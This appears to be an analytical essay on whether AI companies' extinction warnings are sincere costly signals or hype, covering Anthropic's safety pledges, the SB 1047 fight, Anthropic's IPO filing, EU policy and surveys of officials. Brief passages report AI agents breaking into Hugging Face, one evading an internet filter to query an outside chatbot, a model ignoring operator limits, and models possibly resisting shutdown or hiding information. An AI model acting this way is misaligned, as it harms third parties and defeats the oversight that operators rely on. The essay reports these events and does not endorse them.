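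- Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start whatever happens later, as when someone builds a testing laboratory.
- Instalment costs fall due over time, for example when a company agrees to continuing inspections.
- Reducible costs are also paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back, as a company might by investing in models that are easier to understand.

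It is hard to judge AI companies by their spending on safety, because that spending can be a reducible cost, meaning one that a company later earns back. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its safety work, because businesses want models that they can understand and control. If he is right, a company with no fear of extinction would pay for much of that work anyway. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. A speech about extinction is very easy to fake and a large research budget is harder, but Anthropic hasn't published how much it spends. It has said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026 went to safety.

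Anthropic's early restraint is a better example of a costly signal. It had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but chose not to release it. The CSET study treated the delay as an instalment cost that showed a willingness to avoid a frantic race. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time and had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. Amodei says Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. The claim is plausible, since ChatGPT became the name people associate with chatbots. But it is also a flattering account, given on a podcast in retrospect by the company's chief executive, and the delay may have had ordinary causes, such as doubts about whether the product was ready.

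Dubach points to another act, Amodei's refusal to become head of OpenAI. OpenAI's board offered him the job, or a merger of the two companies, in November 2023, when it briefly dismissed Altman. Dubach calls the refusal the most expensive signal Amodei could have sent that he believed in Anthropic's approach to safety. It may have cost him no money. When Anthropic sold shares three years later, he and his six co-founders together held about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly 150 billion dollars. He couldn't have known that in 2023, when OpenAI was much larger than Anthropic. But people also turn down such jobs because they like running their own business.

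### The fight over SB 1047

Companies that keep building a technology they call dangerous usually say that if they stopped alone, someone less careful would take the lead. This explanation is hard to test because an executive who would most like every company to slow down and one who would most like to win the race both have reason not to slow down alone. Without a rule that binds everyone, both keep building and can say they would welcome coordination. Their behaviour differs only when someone proposes a rule that would bind their competitors too.

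In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to NDTV, developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care that it didn't cause a catastrophe, and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply. The bill dealt with the kind of danger that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had asked the world to take seriously a year earlier, though it wouldn't have slowed every company down.

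OpenAI opposed the California AI safety bill. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said that it supported federal regulation, and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision in the letter. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company's position. Google and Meta also objected to the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

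OpenAI may really have preferred one national law to fifty different state laws, as many companies do. Or it may have asked for a national law because Congress was unlikely to pass one soon, in which case it was in effect asking for no law. Wiener's reply supports the second explanation, because a company that agreed with the bill's aims would normally have explained which parts wouldn't work. OpenAI's opposition to the bill is hard to reconcile with the idea that its leaders were so frightened that they wanted somebody to restrain the whole industry, or with some critics' view that the warnings were meant to produce regulation.

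Most of the industry fought the bill, but Anthropic gave it qualified support, even though it would have applied to Anthropic. The company first offered its support if legislators amended the bill. In August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Amodei added that the company wasn't certain of this and still found some parts worrying or ambiguous, as Nidumolu reported for Reuters. Anthropic had helped to soften the bill before supporting it, which is what critics mean when they say that AI companies want rules they can write themselves.

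### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle called this sort of mixed alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed the same laws because they stood to make money when the legal shops closed. The two groups didn't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass laws that also benefited the bootleggers.

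In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear catastrophe and the bootleggers would be companies that expect regulation to hurt their competitors. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses executives of being bootleggers who want rules that legalise their worst practices and make life harder for smaller or foreign companies. Even if he is right, the Baptists in Yandle's account can be sincere, and the law both groups want may or may not be a good one.

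A company has reason to act as a bootlegger only if a rule hurts its competitors more than it hurts the company. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million spared most small developers and covered the leading ones, which may be why most of the possible bootleggers opposed the bill. A licence that every developer had to buy would suit a large company much better, so OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 doesn't prove that it would oppose every rule.

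A general pause might also suit a company that was ahead. AI Productivity argues that any pause would favour whoever is closest to the frontier, and that Anthropic is very close. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. News reports turned this into a call for a pause. Bode dismissed the passage as "zero calorie fantasy fluff" that had brought Anthropic a lot of free marketing.

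He is right that Anthropic committed to nothing in the passage. The argument about the leader is less convincing. A pause that applied to every company would protect Anthropic's position, but it would also delay the new models that bring in its revenue, and competitors could use the time to improve their existing products. OpenAI was also at or near the front for most of 2026, so by the same reasoning it should have wanted a pause just as much.

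### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic used to have a stronger commitment, which in CSET's terms tied its hands. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised not to release models above certain levels of danger until it had suitable safeguards, and to define each danger level before building a model that reached the level below.

Anthropic loosened its safety commitments twice. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without having defined the fourth as fully as it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set thresholds for the fourth level, though it lacked the detailed early-warning tests promised in the first version. In February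 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

If Anthropic was sincere, it dropped the pledge because it had learned that stopping alone achieves nothing when others carry on. If it was self-serving, it kept the pledge while that attracted safety-minded staff and friendly coverage without any sacrifice, and dropped it once a sacrifice seemed likely. Either way, the pledge was a weaker signal than it had seemed. A promise like this is credible only if breaking it would hurt the company, and nine months after breaking this one Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars.

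Anthropic did lose business over another refusal at about the same time. It wouldn't allow the US military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department stopped using the model and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders will give up business for a principle, but the principle concerned how governments use AI, not extinction.

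OpenAI later made larger sacrifices. On 18 August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it said it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its operators' limits in internal tests.

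These acts delayed OpenAI in a race in which a few months matter, so they are hard to explain as advertising. If it only wanted to look powerful, it could have described the incidents and kept training. Fear of human extinction could explain the delay, but so could ordinary business concerns. OpenAI's systems had attacked a real company, and any business would worry about lawsuits after that. A model that ignores its instructions is also a faulty product, and a manufacturer would hold it back even if the worst it could do was delete a customer's files. OpenAI didn't abandon the line of models, and by late October thezvi was already waiting for version 6.2.

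On September 12th Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must "pace the frontier". Ten days later the company released a new version of Opus, its leading model. Its later share prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He also finds that the company's core business plan is to have its models build their successors, which the company says could make AI harder to control.

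The combination of a moving essay and an on-time product launch is consistent with cynicism, but also with sincerely holding Amodei's view that only a joint slowdown would help. The offer to admit evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, since outsiders with access could find and publish things that embarrass the company. The strength of that evidence depends on what Anthropic lets them publish, and Anthropic had already redacted important data in METR's report.

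### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares in the United States has to publish a prospectus, called an S-1, listing the main risks to its business. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, so readers can compare the company's public warnings with what it tells potential investors.

In the most quoted sentence of its IPO filing, Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it is misused or allowed too much autonomy. Wang and Soni (2026), who reviewed a draft for Reuters, observed in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Anthropic also said in the draft that models might resist being shut down, conceal information, or notice that they were being tested. Risk factors filled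 93 of the final version's 335 pages (about 28 percent), compared with 38 of 277 pages (about 14 percent) in the earlier filing by SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI.

An article in The State of AI says that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence and use it to stand out from its competitors. The article argues that the same statement in a prospectus is a legal representation about what managers believe could go wrong, and that shareholders can sue if it misleads them.

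But companies face this legal liability mostly for leaving risks out. Omitting a real danger may lead to an expensive lawsuit, so lawyers have reason to include even far-fetched ones, which do the company little harm. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The warning therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought an AI catastrophe plausible enough to mention, but not how likely Amodei thinks it is.

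Thezvi found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays down the danger, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, the prospectus attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers. If Anthropic believed that fear of extinction attracted investors, it would have little reason to play down the risk in a document written for them.

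The founders' letter to shareholders in the same document is closer to what critics describe. It says that building AI means harnessing cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The letter presents danger as a consequence of the power that readers are being invited to invest in. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, concludes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The letter supports that conclusion better than the 93 pages of risk factors do, but it talks about avoiding dangers in general and doesn't forecast extinction.

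Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation might cost it money. Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that the possible consequences Anthropic listed include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting its staff. This conflicts with the claim that warnings win a company lenient treatment, at least under the Trump administration. In the filing, Anthropic also says that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

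Even so, Anthropic told investors that it believes in building trustworthy AI and "that the market will reward it", though it also said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. A reputation for safety can be worth money without extinction warnings, since a bank wants a chatbot that won't leak its customers' data. Warnings may still increase the value of that reputation by making customers care more about safety.

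### Whether investors pay for warnings

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at 83 dollars, above the range it first proposed, and they closed the day at 97.17 dollars, up 17 percent. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at that point at about 1.3 trillion dollars, or 1.8 trillion counting shares promised to staff.

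So an explicit mention of existential risk didn't deter investors, but the price can't show whether it attracted them. What is known about their thinking suggests that other factors affected the price. In early October, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and days after Reuters reported the wording of the draft, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to about $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and lowered it again after technology shares fell on 5 November.

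Many buyers also had reasons unrelated to what Anthropic says about danger. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy whatever is in the index they track, would buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies invested 26 billion dollars in a separate private sale, and several of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing power. One analyst thought some investors didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Critics say the warnings encourage this fear of missing out, but a 47 percent rise in revenue in one quarter could also produce it.

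By Anthropic's own account, it wins customers when people try Claude for themselves, find it useful and press their employers to buy it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's prospectus as calling individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". This is weak evidence that sales don't depend on fear, because a company would be unlikely to say in a prospectus that it scares people into buying. But it fits the rapid growth of Claude Code, a tool that programmers can judge by whether their programs run.

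Nobody appears to have published an event study, or any other causal study, on whether extinction warnings raise the share prices or funding of AI companies. An event study is the standard method for testing whether an announcement moved a share price. Economists estimate how the share normally moves with the market and subtract that from its actual change on the day of the announcement. If a share usually rises 1.5 percent when the market rises 1 percent, but rises 4 percent on an announcement day when the market rises 1 percent, the unexplained part is 2.5 percentage points.

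A study of how share prices responded to these warnings would be difficult to do well. OpenAI is still privately owned, and Anthropic was until November 2026, so for most of the famous warnings there was no share price to examine. A researcher could use Nvidia or Microsoft instead, but other news also affects their share prices. Nvidia's market value first passed a trillion dollars on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, but Nvidia had announced a surprisingly high sales forecast six days earlier, which makes it hard to attribute the rise to the statement.

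Even now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, a modest effect of warnings on their price could escape notice. If the unexplained part of the price typically varies by 3 percentage points a day, a researcher averaging over 20 separate warnings could measure their effect only to within about 1.3 points either way. That margin is about 17 billion dollars for a company worth 1.3 trillion dollars.

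## Lawmakers and officials

The benefit claim also covers advantages that wouldn't show up in a share price, such as a weak law or a trusting regulator. Existential-risk claims could help companies gain these by making officials overrate AI, or by steering them towards rules that suit its makers. Either effect can occur without the other, since a senator in awe of AI may regulate it harshly, and one who thinks it overrated may let the companies police themselves.

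### AlgorithmWatch on the EU

Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, thinks the warnings changed European policy. He contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, the heads of several tobacco firms decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube were still arguing in court that the evidence of harm from addictive design was too weak. Even nuclear power companies, which do face a risk of catastrophe, have always played it down, so he considers the AI companies' warnings a radically new strategy.

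Kayser-Bril thinks the AI companies had a good reason to warn of extinction in early 2023. Politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, threatened profits. The warnings made those problems look small and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control what they had built. His evidence is a sequence of documents and events that anyone can check.

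He writes that official lists of AI risks never mentioned the collapse of society before 2023, citing American documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act fits this claim, because it sorted uses of AI by the danger to people's safety and rights. But the best-known American report of 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, contradicts it. In that report, a committee of the Obama White House described a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control and people may die out. The committee knew that influential figures in industry had voiced this fear, and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. American officials had therefore heard the warning years before the extinction statement. By 2023 they had also seen ChatGPT, which could explain a change of attitude even without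 the companies' warnings.

Kayser-Bril next cites a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave to the European Parliament in September 2023, and correctly reports that she repeated the words of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. But she also urged lawmakers to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, and she presented voluntary promises as a way for companies to follow its principles before it took effect. The speech is good evidence that the statement had reached the top of the EU, but it is poor evidence that von der Leyen preferred promises to law and little evidence of what she thought existing systems could do.

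Kayser-Bril's argument ends with the claim that she pushed a few months later to water down much of the Act. But in those months the Act became stricter for the companies in one important respect. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special duties for the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The version that negotiators agreed in December 2023 did, although France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace these duties with self-regulation. The duties can't be credited to the extinction statement, because committees of the European Parliament had voted for similar ones on 11 May 2023, before it appeared.

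The Act did get weaker later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes that became law in July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. This partly fits Kayser-Bril's account, because the postponed duties deal with present harms, while the duties on general-purpose models stayed. But the Commission made its proposal more than two years after the speech and gave other reasons for postponing the duties, including the burden on European businesses and unfinished technical standards. Kayser-Bril infers cause from the order of events, which fits the Commission's reasons just as well.

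Kayser-Bril also cites the hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes in capsules, as a precedent. He says Elon Musk promoted it in 2013 to stop a high-speed railway in California. California kept building the railway, so the example is better evidence of a motive than of a tactic that works.

### The claim of political lock-in

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue similarly in the journal *AI and Ethics* that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy decisions and "creating political lock-in effects". Lock-in usually means that an early decision makes later alternatives expensive or impossible, as when a country builds all its railways to one gauge.

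Their examples include von der Leyen's speech, California's SB 1047, and Yoshua Bengio's appointment in October 2024 to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. None of these is a clear case of lock-in. The speech was not legally binding, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Bengio's group was working out how companies should meet duties that the AI Act had already created.

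The American example that Bareis and colleagues give is weaker still. They write that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. But Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of such warnings, and the administration Vance joined issued an order in its first week to remove barriers to AI.

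Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results. They found many speculative estimates of probability and very few papers that considered chips, money or politics. These findings are evidence about how well academics have supported their forecasts, but they can't show what influenced legislators. The study's remarks about policy come from its introduction, not from the review.

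Price draws the opposite lesson from the idea that early decisions about a technology constrain later ones. He thinks it is a reason to address near and distant risks together, because rules that ignore either could be hard to fix.

### Whether present harms lost out

Near the end of 2023, a writer who works on AI governance looked for signs that talk of extinction had drawn government attention away from AI's present harms, and found few. If it had, laws and funding to address those harms should have declined after the spring of that year.

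President Biden's executive order on AI, announced that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had warned about distraction but called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. The Bletchley Park summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international talks were better places to deal with bias and misinformation.

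Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for such work.

The same writer used Google searches to estimate whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in 14 related topics, people and organisations. The effect was too small to distinguish from zero for 10 of them. Interest rose in the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender and fell in copyright and "AI ethics", though most people who search for copyright aren't thinking about AI.

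These are weak indicators. GPT-4 came out in the same weeks as the warnings and raised interest in AI in general, and a statistical adjustment can only partly remove that effect. The writer also counted the Twitter followers of AI's critics, but a critic may gain followers by attacking claims of doom without drawing more attention to her own subject. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so the grants of August 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. The writer was also closer to people who fear extinction than to those who work on present harms.

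Still, the evidence counts against a rapid or complete displacement, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do for individual readers. It would be a mistake to read too much into any one document, though. Trump revoked Biden's order, including its protections against bias, on his first day back in office.

### An experiment on state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story about AI, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each message presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, and invited the legislator to a webinar.

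Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if three offices in 100 had responded to a control message, about four would have responded to a story. Schiff and Schiff treat expert information and stories as equally effective. Offices in states without AI laws responded more than others, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and resources.

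*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about growing competition between the United States and China and another about the faulty face match that led to Robert Williams's arrest. Ethical messages engaged legislators as much as competitive ones did, regardless of party. None of the messages was framed around existential risk.

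That result fits poorly with part of Kayser-Bril's account. He suggests that politicians took to extinction because they found it more relatable than statistical bias. The story of Williams is about a system that fails, and it belonged to a set of messages that interested legislators as much as stories about a technological race did. Campaigners against present harms can apparently get a politician to open a link without claiming that AI could end the world. But if stories interest legislators as much as facts do, a vivid and poorly supported story about extinction might interest them too.

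The experiment can't settle whether it would. A click shows interest, and a staff member may have been the one who clicked. Schiff and Schiff didn't measure whether anyone came to think AI more capable or voted differently. They ran the experiment a year before ChatGPT, when the debate in Washington was about other things. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) identifies the economic, geopolitical and ethical sides of AI as the most prominent themes in efforts to influence American policymakers.

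### What officials believe AI can do

No published survey seems to have asked the same officials about AI's capabilities before and after the warnings of 2023. The closest to an earlier baseline is a follow-up to the email experiment by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which asked state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 what they knew about AI, whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and which rules they wanted. Only 129 offices answered, about 2 percent of those invited. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll published in the weeks after the extinction statement, 44 percent of British MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

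Officials' views in 2026 are better documented, at least in the United States. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, and half had at least ten years' experience there. Sixty-three percent expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, although the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

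So people with experience of government take seriously the main idea behind the extinction warnings, that AI could escape human control, but they distinguish it from extinction. Eighty-seven percent put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 percent or more, while only one in four gave a probability that high to a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62 percent gave AI a 10 percent or greater chance of escaping control but a less than 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. Their most common worry was misuse of AI by adversaries, which 72 percent ranked among the top three threats, compared with 39 percent for humans gradually handing over decisions to AI.

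Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the respondents' timelines are close to those of the forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Futures Project. This is only weak evidence that the respondents' beliefs aren't inflated, because the AI Futures Project issues some of the best-known warnings itself. Comparing the respondents with biologists is more informative. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised by how widely respondents agreed that AI raises the risk of biological weapons. She hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. The officials may know about threats that biologists don't, or they may have mistaken precautionary warnings for established facts. In Hong's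 laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better than novices without it, which makes it plausible that the officials were mistaken about the models of 2025.

Mauro records that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that many respondents had recently had to update their predictions. The timing makes it hard to say whether they were responding to what Mythos could do or to the publicity about it. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, supported the survey. Ninety-three percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are probably more concerned about AI than officials who haven't.

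### Rules made amid the warnings

The survey also gives some idea of what officials with these beliefs want done. Cybersecurity Dive reports that roughly a quarter of the respondents wanted federal requirements for AI across all sectors, 31 percent wanted separate requirements for each sector, and 36 percent wanted a mixture, so about nine in ten wanted requirements of some kind. If frightening officials were a way to get lenient rules, more of them would probably favour leaving the companies alone.

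Campaigners have used the companies' warnings to ask for restraint. ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent extinction from superintelligence, tells lawmakers that even the heads of major AI companies have warned of it. ControlAI (2026) says that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, but that most decision-makers were still "in the dark". Fortune (2026) reported that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the group's campaign in Britain. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three people did the group's work in the British parliament, and they began with no contacts there. Two debates in the Lords followed, and in March 2026 MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill.

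The British government has been more guarded. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan said there was considerable debate about artificial general intelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An executive's warning can evidently reach a minister and be used to argue for restricting the executive's company, yet not lead to any law.

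Washington's AI rules are lenient, but the officials responsible for them mostly reject the warnings of existential risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe executive orders in which Trump put removing barriers ahead of adding restrictions. The Pentagon wrote in a strategy it adopted in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In mid-September, days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios.

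A critic can reply that this is how the hype argument should work, with Trump's officials accepting that AI is immensely powerful, ignoring the part about danger, and concluding that America must get there first. The Pentagon's sentence fits that reading, since "alignment" is a word from the literature on AI risk and the strategy weighs it against speed. But competition with China would have given officials a reason to hurry even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. It was already a familiar theme in 2021, when Schiff and Schiff put it in their emails.

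The accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI is the best American evidence for the critics. It followed a month of increasingly loud warnings and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. But it has no legal force, so the companies can break their promises without penalty. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", so the companies' view of where the technology is heading has reached the White House. It is unclear whether the companies gained from the accord, because Trump had just dismissed guardrails and the alternative may have been no commitments at all.

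Some American politicians have responded more strongly to the behaviour of AI systems than to predictions. After the attack on Hugging Face, leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These steps are small, but they create work and legal risk for the company, and they come from politicians in the president's party as well as from his opponents.

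Other governments have imposed legal obligations on AI companies. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Illinois included an audit requirement in its law SB 315. Neither measure looks like a reward for frightening people, although an audit requirement, like a licence, could suit large companies better than start-ups.

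These governments don't fit a simple prediction that extinction talk produces lenient rules. The American executive has been the most dismissive of the danger and the most lenient, while the EU, whose leader repeated the extinction statement, has the strictest law. The two have very different traditions of regulation, so comparing them can't show that the warnings made Europe strict, but it does make it hard to argue that they made America lenient.

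### Officials who can test for themselves

The national security specialists thought the United States government couldn't test AI models itself and so had to rely on what their makers said. According to the survey's findings, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, a government without its own benchmarks must take claims "on faith rather than measurement". Respondents also feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, because officials depend on that industry for expertise. A company could exploit this dependence as easily with false reassurance as with an exaggerated warning.

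A company's exaggeration can matter much less once a government laboratory has tested its models. In the earlier example of the company that gains from warnings, 27 warnings were justified and 35 were not. Suppose a government laboratory tests all 62 models, correctly flagging nine in ten of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging one in ten of the safe ones. The probability that a model is dangerous then rises from 0.44 to about 0.87 if the laboratory flags it, and falls to about 0.08 if it doesn't.

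Britain's AI Security Institute does this work for cyberattacks. Its tests confirmed much of Anthropic's warning about Mythos but were less reassuring about Astra than OpenAI had been. The British government launched the institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, when ministers were preoccupied with extreme risks. Talk of extinction therefore probably helped create a body that can contradict the companies, which is an odd result if such talk was meant to keep officials dependent on them. The United States set up a similar institute, but the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that Jacobson and colleagues treat as one sign of a shift in policy.

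An experiment published in 2021 gives some reason to think that officials would listen to test results. The policymakers in it changed their beliefs and preferences in the direction of new evidence, whether or not the evidence was welcome. But the experiment wasn't about AI, and no test can settle a forecast about systems that nobody has built. Testers also usually need the company's cooperation to see a model before its release, so officials may still have to take the company's word for what it has decided not to show them.
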